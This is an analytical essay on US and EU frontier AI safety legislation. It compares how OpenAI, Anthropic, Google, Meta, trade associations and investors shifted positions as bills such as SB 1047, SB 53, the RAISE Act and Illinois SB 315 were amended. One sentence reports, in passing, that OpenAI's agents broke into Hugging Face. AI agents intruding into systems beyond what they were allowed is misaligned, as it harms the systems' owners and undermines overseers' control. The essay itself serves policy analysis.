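| Date | Federal measure | New safety duties for developers | Effect on state laws |
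|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None | No state AI regulation for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None | Lawsuits against states, and loss of some broadband money |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits twice a year | No state laws on developing models for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Much the same, in tiers by size of developer | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
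| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Stricter, with checks on AI systems that help build their successors | Stricter state laws survive |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. Trump then signed the executive order, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House panel that one aim was to spare startups from following many states' rules, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). That is a sensible reason to override some state laws, but it hardly applies to SB 53 or RAISE, which do not cover most startups.

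Neither the moratorium nor the order would have replaced the state laws it removed with any safety duty. The technology industry nonetheless welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The parts of the industry that were happy to have no rules at all mostly wanted fewer rules when they called for federal ones. By contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

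The executive branch also pressured individual states. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's discrimination law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The law was not about frontier safety, but the episode showed developers that they could sometimes weaken a state law without Congress.

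The June 2026 draft would probably have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary in *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). In return, large developers would have faced outside audits twice a year, whereas Illinois requires one. Some industry groups opposed the draft, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). These industry groups thus rejected a single national standard that came with heavy duties, although they may have had other objections to the 269-page draft.

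OpenAI's position changed more. In a policy agenda published the day before the draft came out, OpenAI (2026) supported the California, New York and Illinois laws and called for a federal framework that would require the government to evaluate the most capable models. The company wanted this framework, once it existed, to preempt state laws on the same risks. On September 9 Lehane went further, calling for mandatory national safety rules and saying states should keep acting until Congress did. He called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national standard. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to create a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks.

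NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and said OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI models can do. The announcement also came weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when opposing all regulation would have been hard to defend. Critics close to the White House argued instead that the leading companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's request that the rules cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier counts against that theory.

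OpenAI gave up little with parts of its September announcement, because the four California bills had already passed the legislature and Congress had only a few months left to pass a federal law. Employers who expected Medicare to pass had also praised the milder version. OpenAI's earlier endorsements of three state laws that bind it directly, one of which requires yearly outside audits, are better evidence that it had stopped treating state regulation as unacceptable in itself. This may be partly because the three laws are similar. OpenAI still objects to the Massachusetts reviews, which no other state requires. It prefers that outside technical assessments be required at the federal level, with uniform rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. This preference for federal rules has been the most consistent part of its position since 2024.

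Trahan's November outline would do more than any earlier proposal to distinguish companies that mainly want good national rules from those that mainly want relief from state legislatures, because it offers federal duties without protection from stricter state laws. The first group could accept it, but the second would gain almost nothing. Schruers said at the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach, which the outline would not guarantee. OpenAI has left itself room to support or oppose the outline. In June it wanted a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, but in September Lehane did not repeat the request and wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

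## How positions moved when bills were amended

On August 15, 2024, Scott Wiener accepted amendments to SB 1047 that addressed several of the industry's objections. Most of the bill's opponents stated their positions again over the next three weeks. If one of those objections drove a company's opposition, the company should have softened its position after the amendments.

### The August 2024 amendments

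The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table matches the main changes with the objections they addressed.

| Objection | Who had raised it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A new agency would have too much discretion | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | No Frontier Model Division; an existing agency took three of its powers |
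| Founders could go to prison | Andreessen Horowitz, startup founders | No penalty of perjury |
| Nobody could define "reasonable assurance" | Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and others | "Reasonable care" |
| The state could punish a developer before any harm | Anthropic | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
| A court could order a developer to delete its model | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | The bill no longer named deletion or shutdown as remedies |
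| People who modify open models would take on duties | Andreessen Horowitz | No duties below $10 million of fine-tuning, and no agency could lower that figure |
| Developers could not specify every test before training | Anthropic | Developers had to record specific tests before release instead |

Wiener also dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices. Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state. The rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

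Critics of the amended SB 1047 disagreed about whether the amendments had weakened it. An opponent writing in From the New World said Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only". Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Both sides were partly right, because the Government Operations Agency took over the power to change the compute threshold, issue guidance and regulate auditors, but the state lost most of its power to fine a developer that had hurt nobody.

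### Who changed position on SB 1047

Anthropic is the only major company known to have changed its position. On August 21 it told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This shift is good evidence that enforcement before harm had been one reason for opposition.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, after several months of contact with his staff. Wiener replied that the letter did not "criticize a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, because OpenAI mainly objected to a state regulating frontier models at all.

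Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener of August 2 set out seven objections. The amendments fully met the one about criminal penalties, and the $10 million threshold largely met the one about startups that modify other companies' models. The amendments partly met the objections about civil liability, vagueness, the kill switch and open models. The seventh, that the bill would hurt California's economy, was a prediction that redrafting could not settle. SC Media reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, dismissed the changes as "window dressing" that missed the real criticisms. Either the firm cared mainly about what remained, such as the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or no version of the bill would have satisfied it.

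The perjury clause is the clearest case of an objection that opponents pressed hard but that turned out to matter little. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that AI companies "had been warning loudly" that founders would go to jail. After Wiener removed the clause, no opponent who had raised it is known to have dropped its opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies then cited perjury as their example of an issue at the edges of the bill.

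Other trade associations hardly moved either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom on August 22 for a veto, calling the bill premature and a duplicate of federal work. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and six other groups called it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the changes, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. (R Street was one of the six.)

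Some critics who faced no compliance costs were just as unimpressed by the amendments to SB 1047. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes were "more about optics than substance". He thought they might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had attacked the bill since its release, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that his main criticisms still stood. Continued opposition was therefore not always a bargaining tactic.

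A larger share of legislators voted against the milder, amended bill than against the original. The Senate passed the original 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, so nearly a quarter of those voting opposed it. The votes were in different chambers, but there was also a summer of lobbying between them, and on the day of the amendments eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto.

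### What SB 53 left out

A year later Wiener tried again with SB 53, a much smaller bill. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), it omits SB 1047's pre-training safety procedures, yearly audits, shutdown requirement and fines based on computing cost. Developers have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, but they must tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

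Legislators kept cutting while the bill was in the Assembly. The California Assembly's analysis of September 2025 lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
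- They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.
- They let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models used internally, instead of publishing them.
- They stopped protecting contractors who act as whistleblowers.

SB 53 also resolved most of Anthropic's remaining concerns about SB 1047. It requires no identity checks on cloud customers, sets a longer reporting deadline and has narrower whistleblower protections. It doesn't require audits, so it has no binding rules for auditors.

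### Who still opposed SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. It said the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It also asked for stronger requirements than the amended bill contained, including more detail about developers' tests and a way for regulators to update the rules.

Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and most executives stayed neutral, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a Meta spokesman said that Meta wanted rules that balance guardrails with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction". Chris Lehane of OpenAI still argued for national rules rather than state ones. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would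 put startups at a disadvantage, although its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Opponent or critic | SB 1047 before August 15, 2024 | SB 1047 afterwards | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support if amended | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed | Preferred national rules; not on the Assembly's list of opponents |
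| Google | Opposed | Opposed | Not on the list |
| Meta | Opposed | Would not discuss the changes | Mildly favourable |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | "Window dressing" | Critical |
| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Asked for a veto | Opposed |

Of the fourteen groups that signed the California Chamber's veto request in September 2024, only five appear among the Assembly's registered opponents of SB 53. Four of the five opposed it unless amended, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The coalition had shrunk, though some of the nine missing groups, which include the National Venture Capital Association, may have been content to let others speak for them.

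The remaining trade groups barely changed their positions when the bill was cut back during 2025. Their positions in September were the same as in the California Assembly's July analysis, even though legislators had by then dropped the audits and lowered the fine. The September analysis warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. But the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet had seen the amendments, since they sent Wiener a letter thanking him for them and explaining their remaining objections.

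The associations wanted 60 days to correct violations and a statement in the bill that developers have no duties over models that others have substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They worried that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries of internal risks, and they thought it unnecessary to send these every three months or to have special whistleblower rules. Compliance work was a small part of their complaints. The list is far more specific than their 2024 letter, which said that year's bill was beyond repair. Wiener could have granted most of these requests without abandoning SB 53, so here the associations look like ordinary negotiators.

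Their lead objection, that the bill should also cover risky models from small developers, is harder to take at face value. They cited DeepSeek as an example. But a year earlier the same three associations had warned that SB 1047 would disrupt startups and small businesses, and legislators had just raised SB 53's revenue threshold partly to satisfy opponents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the governor's own experts, did support the associations by advising against thresholds based on a developer's size. Still, granting their request would have put more companies under the law, and it would be odd for a business lobby to want that unless it expected the wider bill to fail.

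The associations had also told Newsom in 2024 that they would support a bill the following year, perhaps one built on federal standards. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but the associations still withheld their support.

Ball's change of mind is more telling than theirs because, by 2025, he had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and been a leading figure in the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws. He told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices".

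### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators change it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these changes are called chapter amendments.

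Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). The sponsors, including Alex Bores, by then a target of industry election spending, secured a few stronger terms. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and charge them a fee. The maximum fines, however, fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) adds that companies reporting an incident may state which parts were under their control and which were due to others. This partly addresses the old complaint about responsibility for other people's misuse.

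OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City's technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for a New York law shows which of their earlier objections had been minor. In 2024 Anthropic had called a 72-hour deadline too short, but the New York law has the same deadline. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it thought states should not regulate frontier models, yet it supported New York's law while continuing to ask for a federal one. Its objection applied equally to both state bills, so something else must have changed, either in what the bills required or in the politics around them.

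### Other explanations for the pattern

SB 1047's late amendments may have come too late to change anyone's mind. They appeared about two weeks before the legislature's final votes, when companies and their associations had already taken public positions. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters did not take the side effects seriously "until very late in the process". But legislators had already made large concessions in June by narrowing the definition of a covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that Wiener had been bullied into this by lobbyists and false claims. Andreessen Horowitz raised its seven objections after the June concessions, so earlier amendments would not have satisfied everyone.

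Incomplete concessions explain more of the remaining opposition. The amended SB 1047 still had the release ban, yearly audits, identity checks and the shutdown requirement, and the California coalition cited the identity checks and shutdown requirement in its September letter. Meta and the open-source groups had good reason to feel that legislators had addressed other critics' complaints rather than theirs. SB 53 dropped all four provisions, and Meta's tone improved.

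SB 53 dropped so much at once that it is a poor guide to which objection mattered most. It also cost less to comply with, so this comparison alone cannot rule out compliance cost as a reason for opposition. The change in July and September 2025 is a better test of that reason, because dropping the audits removed the part of the bill most likely to become expensive. The trade associations did not change their positions, though their members may have valued the amendment.

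Companies may also have stopped fighting because they expected to lose. In 2024 a veto of SB 1047 was a real possibility. In 2025 the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the bill followed a report that Newsom had commissioned. One of the report's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The invented company in the earlier example would pay up to $16 million for a campaign that cut a bill's chances by 20 percentage points, but only about $800,000 for one that cut them by one point. It would then stop campaigning even though it disliked the law as much as before.

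That explanation fits Google and OpenAI, which did not register as opponents of SB 53, better than it fits the trade associations, which kept opposing the bill even though it was almost certain to pass the legislature. It also fits New York less well. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued his order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*), so companies had some reason to hope that such laws would not last. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic had to do most of the same work for California, so defeating New York's version would have spared them very little work.

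## What the same companies said in different jurisdictions

Another way to test an objection is to compare what one company told several governments. The table shows where seven developers stood on the main measures. A blank cell means the company's position is unclear, not that it had none.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts reviews (2026) |
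|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 21 | Signed by August 1 | Asked on August 11 that signing the Code or a federal testing agreement count as compliance | Supported both, December 2025 and May 2026 | Opposed, August: "It just means confusion" |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, July 23; benefits "likely outweigh its costs", August 21 | Signed by August 1 | Endorsed, September 8 | Supported both, December 2025 and May 2026 | Supports: "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" |
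| Google | Opposed: "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" | Signed by August 1, but "we remain concerned" | Not a registered opponent | | Opposed by September |
| Meta | Opposed, June: "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" | Refused, July 18 | "A step in that direction" | | |
| Microsoft | Sent a letter | Signed by August 1 | | | |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, backed the bill in August | Safety chapter only, July 31: "xAI supports AI safety" | | | |
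| Mistral | | Signed by August 1 | | | |

### Who signed the Code

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission set no deadline for signing the Code of Practice, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it asked existing providers to sign before August 1 and promised to publish their names. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta is not on the list, nor are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

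IBM also signed, although it belongs to the AI Alliance, which had opposed SB 1047. IBM may have had little reason to worry about the safety chapter, which is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

xAI signed the safety chapter and nothing else, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. If testing for catastrophic risks had been the most burdensome part of the Code, xAI would have been more likely to skip that chapter and sign the others. Musk had also backed SB 1047, a law that would have applied to xAI's largest models.

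Google published its reservations when it signed, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. It warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, and named three dangers: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. It put Europe's possible gain from AI at €1.4 trillion a year by 2034 but gave no figure for what the Code would cost Google. Its concerns about delays and trade secrets could apply to safety testing, but it did not complain about the cost of the tests.

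### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also recommended that independent experts audit models against set safety thresholds. No state has since passed a law that goes that far.

OpenAI was more guarded in Europe. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, Time magazine reported in June 2023. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

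Altman's positions in the United States and Europe can be reconciled. The licences he proposed would have applied mainly to more powerful future systems, while the European rules threatened to cover products that OpenAI was already selling. But companies can more easily propose strict rules for models they have not built yet, so his Senate testimony is weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, mainly arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. By August 2025 it had signed the EU's Code, and on August 11 it asked Newsom to accept that signature as compliance in California. Lehane (2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*) recommended that the state consider a developer compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal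 agency. OpenAI also had such an agreement, having committed to let CAISI evaluate its models' capabilities in areas that affect national security.

SB 53 was before the Assembly at the time, though Lehane did not name it. He wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and argued that the state should avoid duplicating them. He also warned against a liability regime that would push startups out of the state, and against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which building developers often blame for delays. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to follow inconsistent ones.

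Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that signed the Code would have counted as compliant in California even if it then ignored the Code, and the Commission could not begin enforcing the European duties until August 2026. California could have made a much smaller and sensible concession by accepting the documents that a company prepared for Brussels, which would have saved the company some repeated paperwork at little loss to the state.

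The federal route was even looser. A developer could have satisfied California by agreeing to let CAISI test its models, without publishing a safety framework or reporting any incidents. SB 53 was meant to give the public that information. Even the Code would have been a poor substitute. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament complained that its drafters had removed public transparency provisions at the last minute.

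The idea came back in Illinois the next year in SB 3444, which OpenAI testified for. The bill offered developers a liability shield and let them qualify through the EU's Code or a federal testing agreement. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned in her testimony that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

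### OpenAI in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

Meanwhile, OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to match New York's law to California's SB 53 rather than exceed it, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's summary of Politico's reporting. Hochul did propose almost identical text, though she may have had her own reasons. By May 2026, Lehane was persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that would advance his plan for a national framework, according to *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026).

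Illinois's SB 315 went further than the laws in California and New York by requiring a yearly outside audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, and it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Crowell & Moring reported that OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework written to fit all three states' requirements.

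Other parts of the industry objected to the audits. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, who called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the bill's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and companies that size can afford lawyers. TechNet had a better argument. Its representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

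On July 15, nine days after the Illinois governor signed the bill, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that state laws should require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and "independent, objective audits". He said states should go no further and should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts with access to classified systems. Just over a week later, Massachusetts senators passed their proposal for reviews every 120 days. OpenAI opposed it, and its state policy chief, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion".

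### How much the differences between the laws explain

In the summer of 2025, EU law already bound OpenAI and Google, and signing the voluntary Code was one of two ways to comply. It was also the easier choice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. OpenAI's and Google's signatures therefore do not show that they wanted the law's duties. In California in 2024, they could hope to avoid the proposed duties altogether through a veto, and the governor did veto the bill.

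The companies had also helped shape the Code. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Andrews that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He and four colleagues complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. Industry groups still called the Code too restrictive, but companies are more willing to sign a text after they have softened it.

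Lower compliance costs for a second law are a weaker explanation. If much of the testing done for one government can be reused for another, a company has less reason to fight the second law than the first. But OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the AI Act was already law. From the following year, the Act required them to evaluate their largest models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, so they were about to do much of what California's bill required anyway.

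European enforcement is not obviously more lenient either. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.95 billion for a company with Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion. The maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 on a $1 billion training run would have been $100 million, about a twentieth as much. The Commission can also demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The amended SB 1047 would have allowed most penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

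However, maximum fines are a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. A developer might trust the AI Office, which chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, more than an elected attorney general concerned about the next election. SB 1047 would also have banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", with courts deciding what counted as unreasonable, while the Code lets each company set its own thresholds. A company that objected mainly to that ban could consistently sign the Code and oppose SB 1047.

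### The inconsistencies that remain

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all agreed to testing and reporting in Europe similar to what SB 1047 would have required, which suggests that large developers could have afforded it. OpenAI's 2024 letter did not claim otherwise, so this evidence counts mainly against the trade associations' complaints about cost. Cost could still have mattered for SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and identity checks, which had no close equivalent in the Code.

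OpenAI's argument about national security was inconsistent. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that federal agencies should manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they had the expertise. A year later Lehane asked California to rely on a European code for the same risks, telling Newsom that "national frameworks such as the CAISI or CoP" had the capacity for tests involving sensitive information and national security expertise. CAISI may well have that capacity, but the Code is a set of promises and can't test anything. OpenAI also gave no reason to think that officials in Brussels would have better access to American nuclear secrets than officials in Sacramento. It seems to have cared more about avoiding an additional regulator than about which government had the expertise.

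OpenAI's warning about China also applied to Europe. If Chinese developers gain whenever American developers follow rules that Chinese developers ignore, the Code should have worried OpenAI as much as SB 53 did, yet the company publicized signing it. OpenAI could say it signed because the European duties were unavoidable, but that would not explain why it recommended the Code to California as a global standard.

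OpenAI has argued for uniform state laws more consistently, but its support for the Illinois bill weakens that argument. Illinois broke the uniformity OpenAI wanted by requiring outside audits, which California and New York did not. Kudon complained that the change violated the principle the bill's supporters had started with. OpenAI accepted it, and Lehane said it "complemented" the earlier laws. If OpenAI can accept one stricter state, its objection to Massachusetts must also be about what the reviews involve. The obvious difference from Illinois is that Massachusetts evaluators would publish their own judgment of how dangerous a company's models are.

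Lehane's case against technical reviews by states does not quite fit the Massachusetts proposal either, because private evaluators hired by the developer would do the reviews, not state employees. Those evaluators might lack the classified knowledge needed to judge nuclear risks, which is a fair objection to part of the proposal. But in 2023 Altman asked for outside experts to judge whether models met safety thresholds, which is closer to what Massachusetts senators passed than to the Illinois audit. He wanted a federal system, so the contradiction is only partial.

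Google told Massachusetts that no settled testing standards existed. Yet it signed the Code, which has no common pass mark for tests either. As with OpenAI, the most likely explanation is that Google would rather measure its models against thresholds it chose than have an outsider publish a verdict on them. Its reservations about the Code also support this explanation, since outside evaluators can slow a release and see trade secrets.

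Meta was more consistent than Google or OpenAI. It opposed SB 1047 and also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so it did not accept in Europe what it had called unworkable in California. That consistency does not show that its objections were sound. Mistral argued for lighter rules in 2023 but signed all three chapters of the Code in 2025. As a French company, it had the least chance of avoiding the AI Act.

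### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has supported more of these measures than its competitors, but its positions have shifted too. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". Ten months later it was backing a Massachusetts proposal that no other state had matched. Tokmakov describes its strategy as a ratchet, with each state setting stricter requirements than the last. He quotes Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state policy work, as telling Politico, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore."

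Anthropic's later support for tougher rules was consistent with its earlier statements. In 2024 it predicted that stricter rules might make sense within two or three years. In 2025 it said that Congress was too slow to wait for, and asked for more detailed disclosures than SB 53 required.

The federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, which would override some state laws, is harder to reconcile with its work in the states. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino's defence that Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". Cimino called for preemption to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and said the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important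 role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

The Massachusetts proposal centers on independent evaluation. Anthropic was therefore asking one legislature for the country's strictest evaluation rules while showing Congress a draft that could be read as displacing them. Cimino says this is because some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it limits the states. That may be true, and drafts change. But Anthropic would have objected if OpenAI had publicly praised a state law while privately circulating a bill that might override it.

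Anthropic's position on auditors also shifted. In 2024 it worried about a state agency writing binding rules for them. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to clarify who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how companies could protect proprietary information. According to CBS News, these changes answered concerns from Anthropic, among others, and legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. But Anthropic had supported the bill throughout, so the amendments do not explain why it accepted the audits. It may have accepted them because Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, whereas SB 1047's auditors would also have judged whether the company had taken reasonable care.

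Anthropic also stands to gain from some of the laws it supports. In endorsing SB 53, it wrote that developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". That is a respectable public argument, but the law would also make Anthropic's competitors pay for things Anthropic already does. In Illinois, it opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so such a rule would probably cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, whose chatbot has far more young users.

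## Investors, trade associations and election spending

Many of the most vocal opponents of frontier AI bills would have had no duties under them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, and the trade associations that wrote to Newsom don't train models. None of them would have had to pay for safety tests, so if they opposed the bills out of self-interest, their motive was something other than avoiding their own compliance costs.

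### What they stood to lose

A venture fund buys shares in young companies and makes its money when one of them goes public or is bought by a larger company. A safety law could lower the price of those shares even if it imposed no duties on the fund's companies. Buyers might pay less for a startup that was about to train its first covered model, or for one whose product relied on open models that Meta might stop releasing. A hypothetical fund with $10 billion of shares in AI companies would lose $50 million if the prospect of stricter laws lowered their value by 0.5%.

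The startups mostly feared losing access to open models, since hardly any of them could expect to train a covered model themselves.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) presented venture funds' interests as California's. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), sent on August 6, noted that the state had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, and argued that "even a slight migration of AI startups" could reduce its revenue. This loss depended on startups leaving because of a bill that exempted nearly all of them. The association also wrote that the bill was meant to stop models from causing "any kind of foreseeable harm", although it covered only mass casualties and harms of similar gravity.

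Trade associations need positions that most of their members can share. Few members of a state chamber of commerce will ever train a frontier model, but most would rather not see a precedent for regulating a technology before it has harmed anyone.

### Y Combinator's letter and Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

Y Combinator funds early-stage startups in return for shares. About half of its companies were working on AI by June 2024, according to a Politico newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Y Combinator collected signatures for its letter against SB 1047 in under 48 hours. The speed suggests that founders were worried, but few could have had time to ask a lawyer to read the bill.

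About 140 startups signed the letter against the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. They predicted that liability for misuse would "discourage investment in AI research" and that the bill could undermine competition. They wanted the people who abuse a model to be held responsible instead of its developer. They also made the claim about jail that Wiener disputed.

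Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for visitors to send. In a June question-and-answer piece on the firm's site, its partner Anjney Midha said it was hard to overstate "just how blindsided" startups, founders and investors felt. The bill had been public for four months by then.

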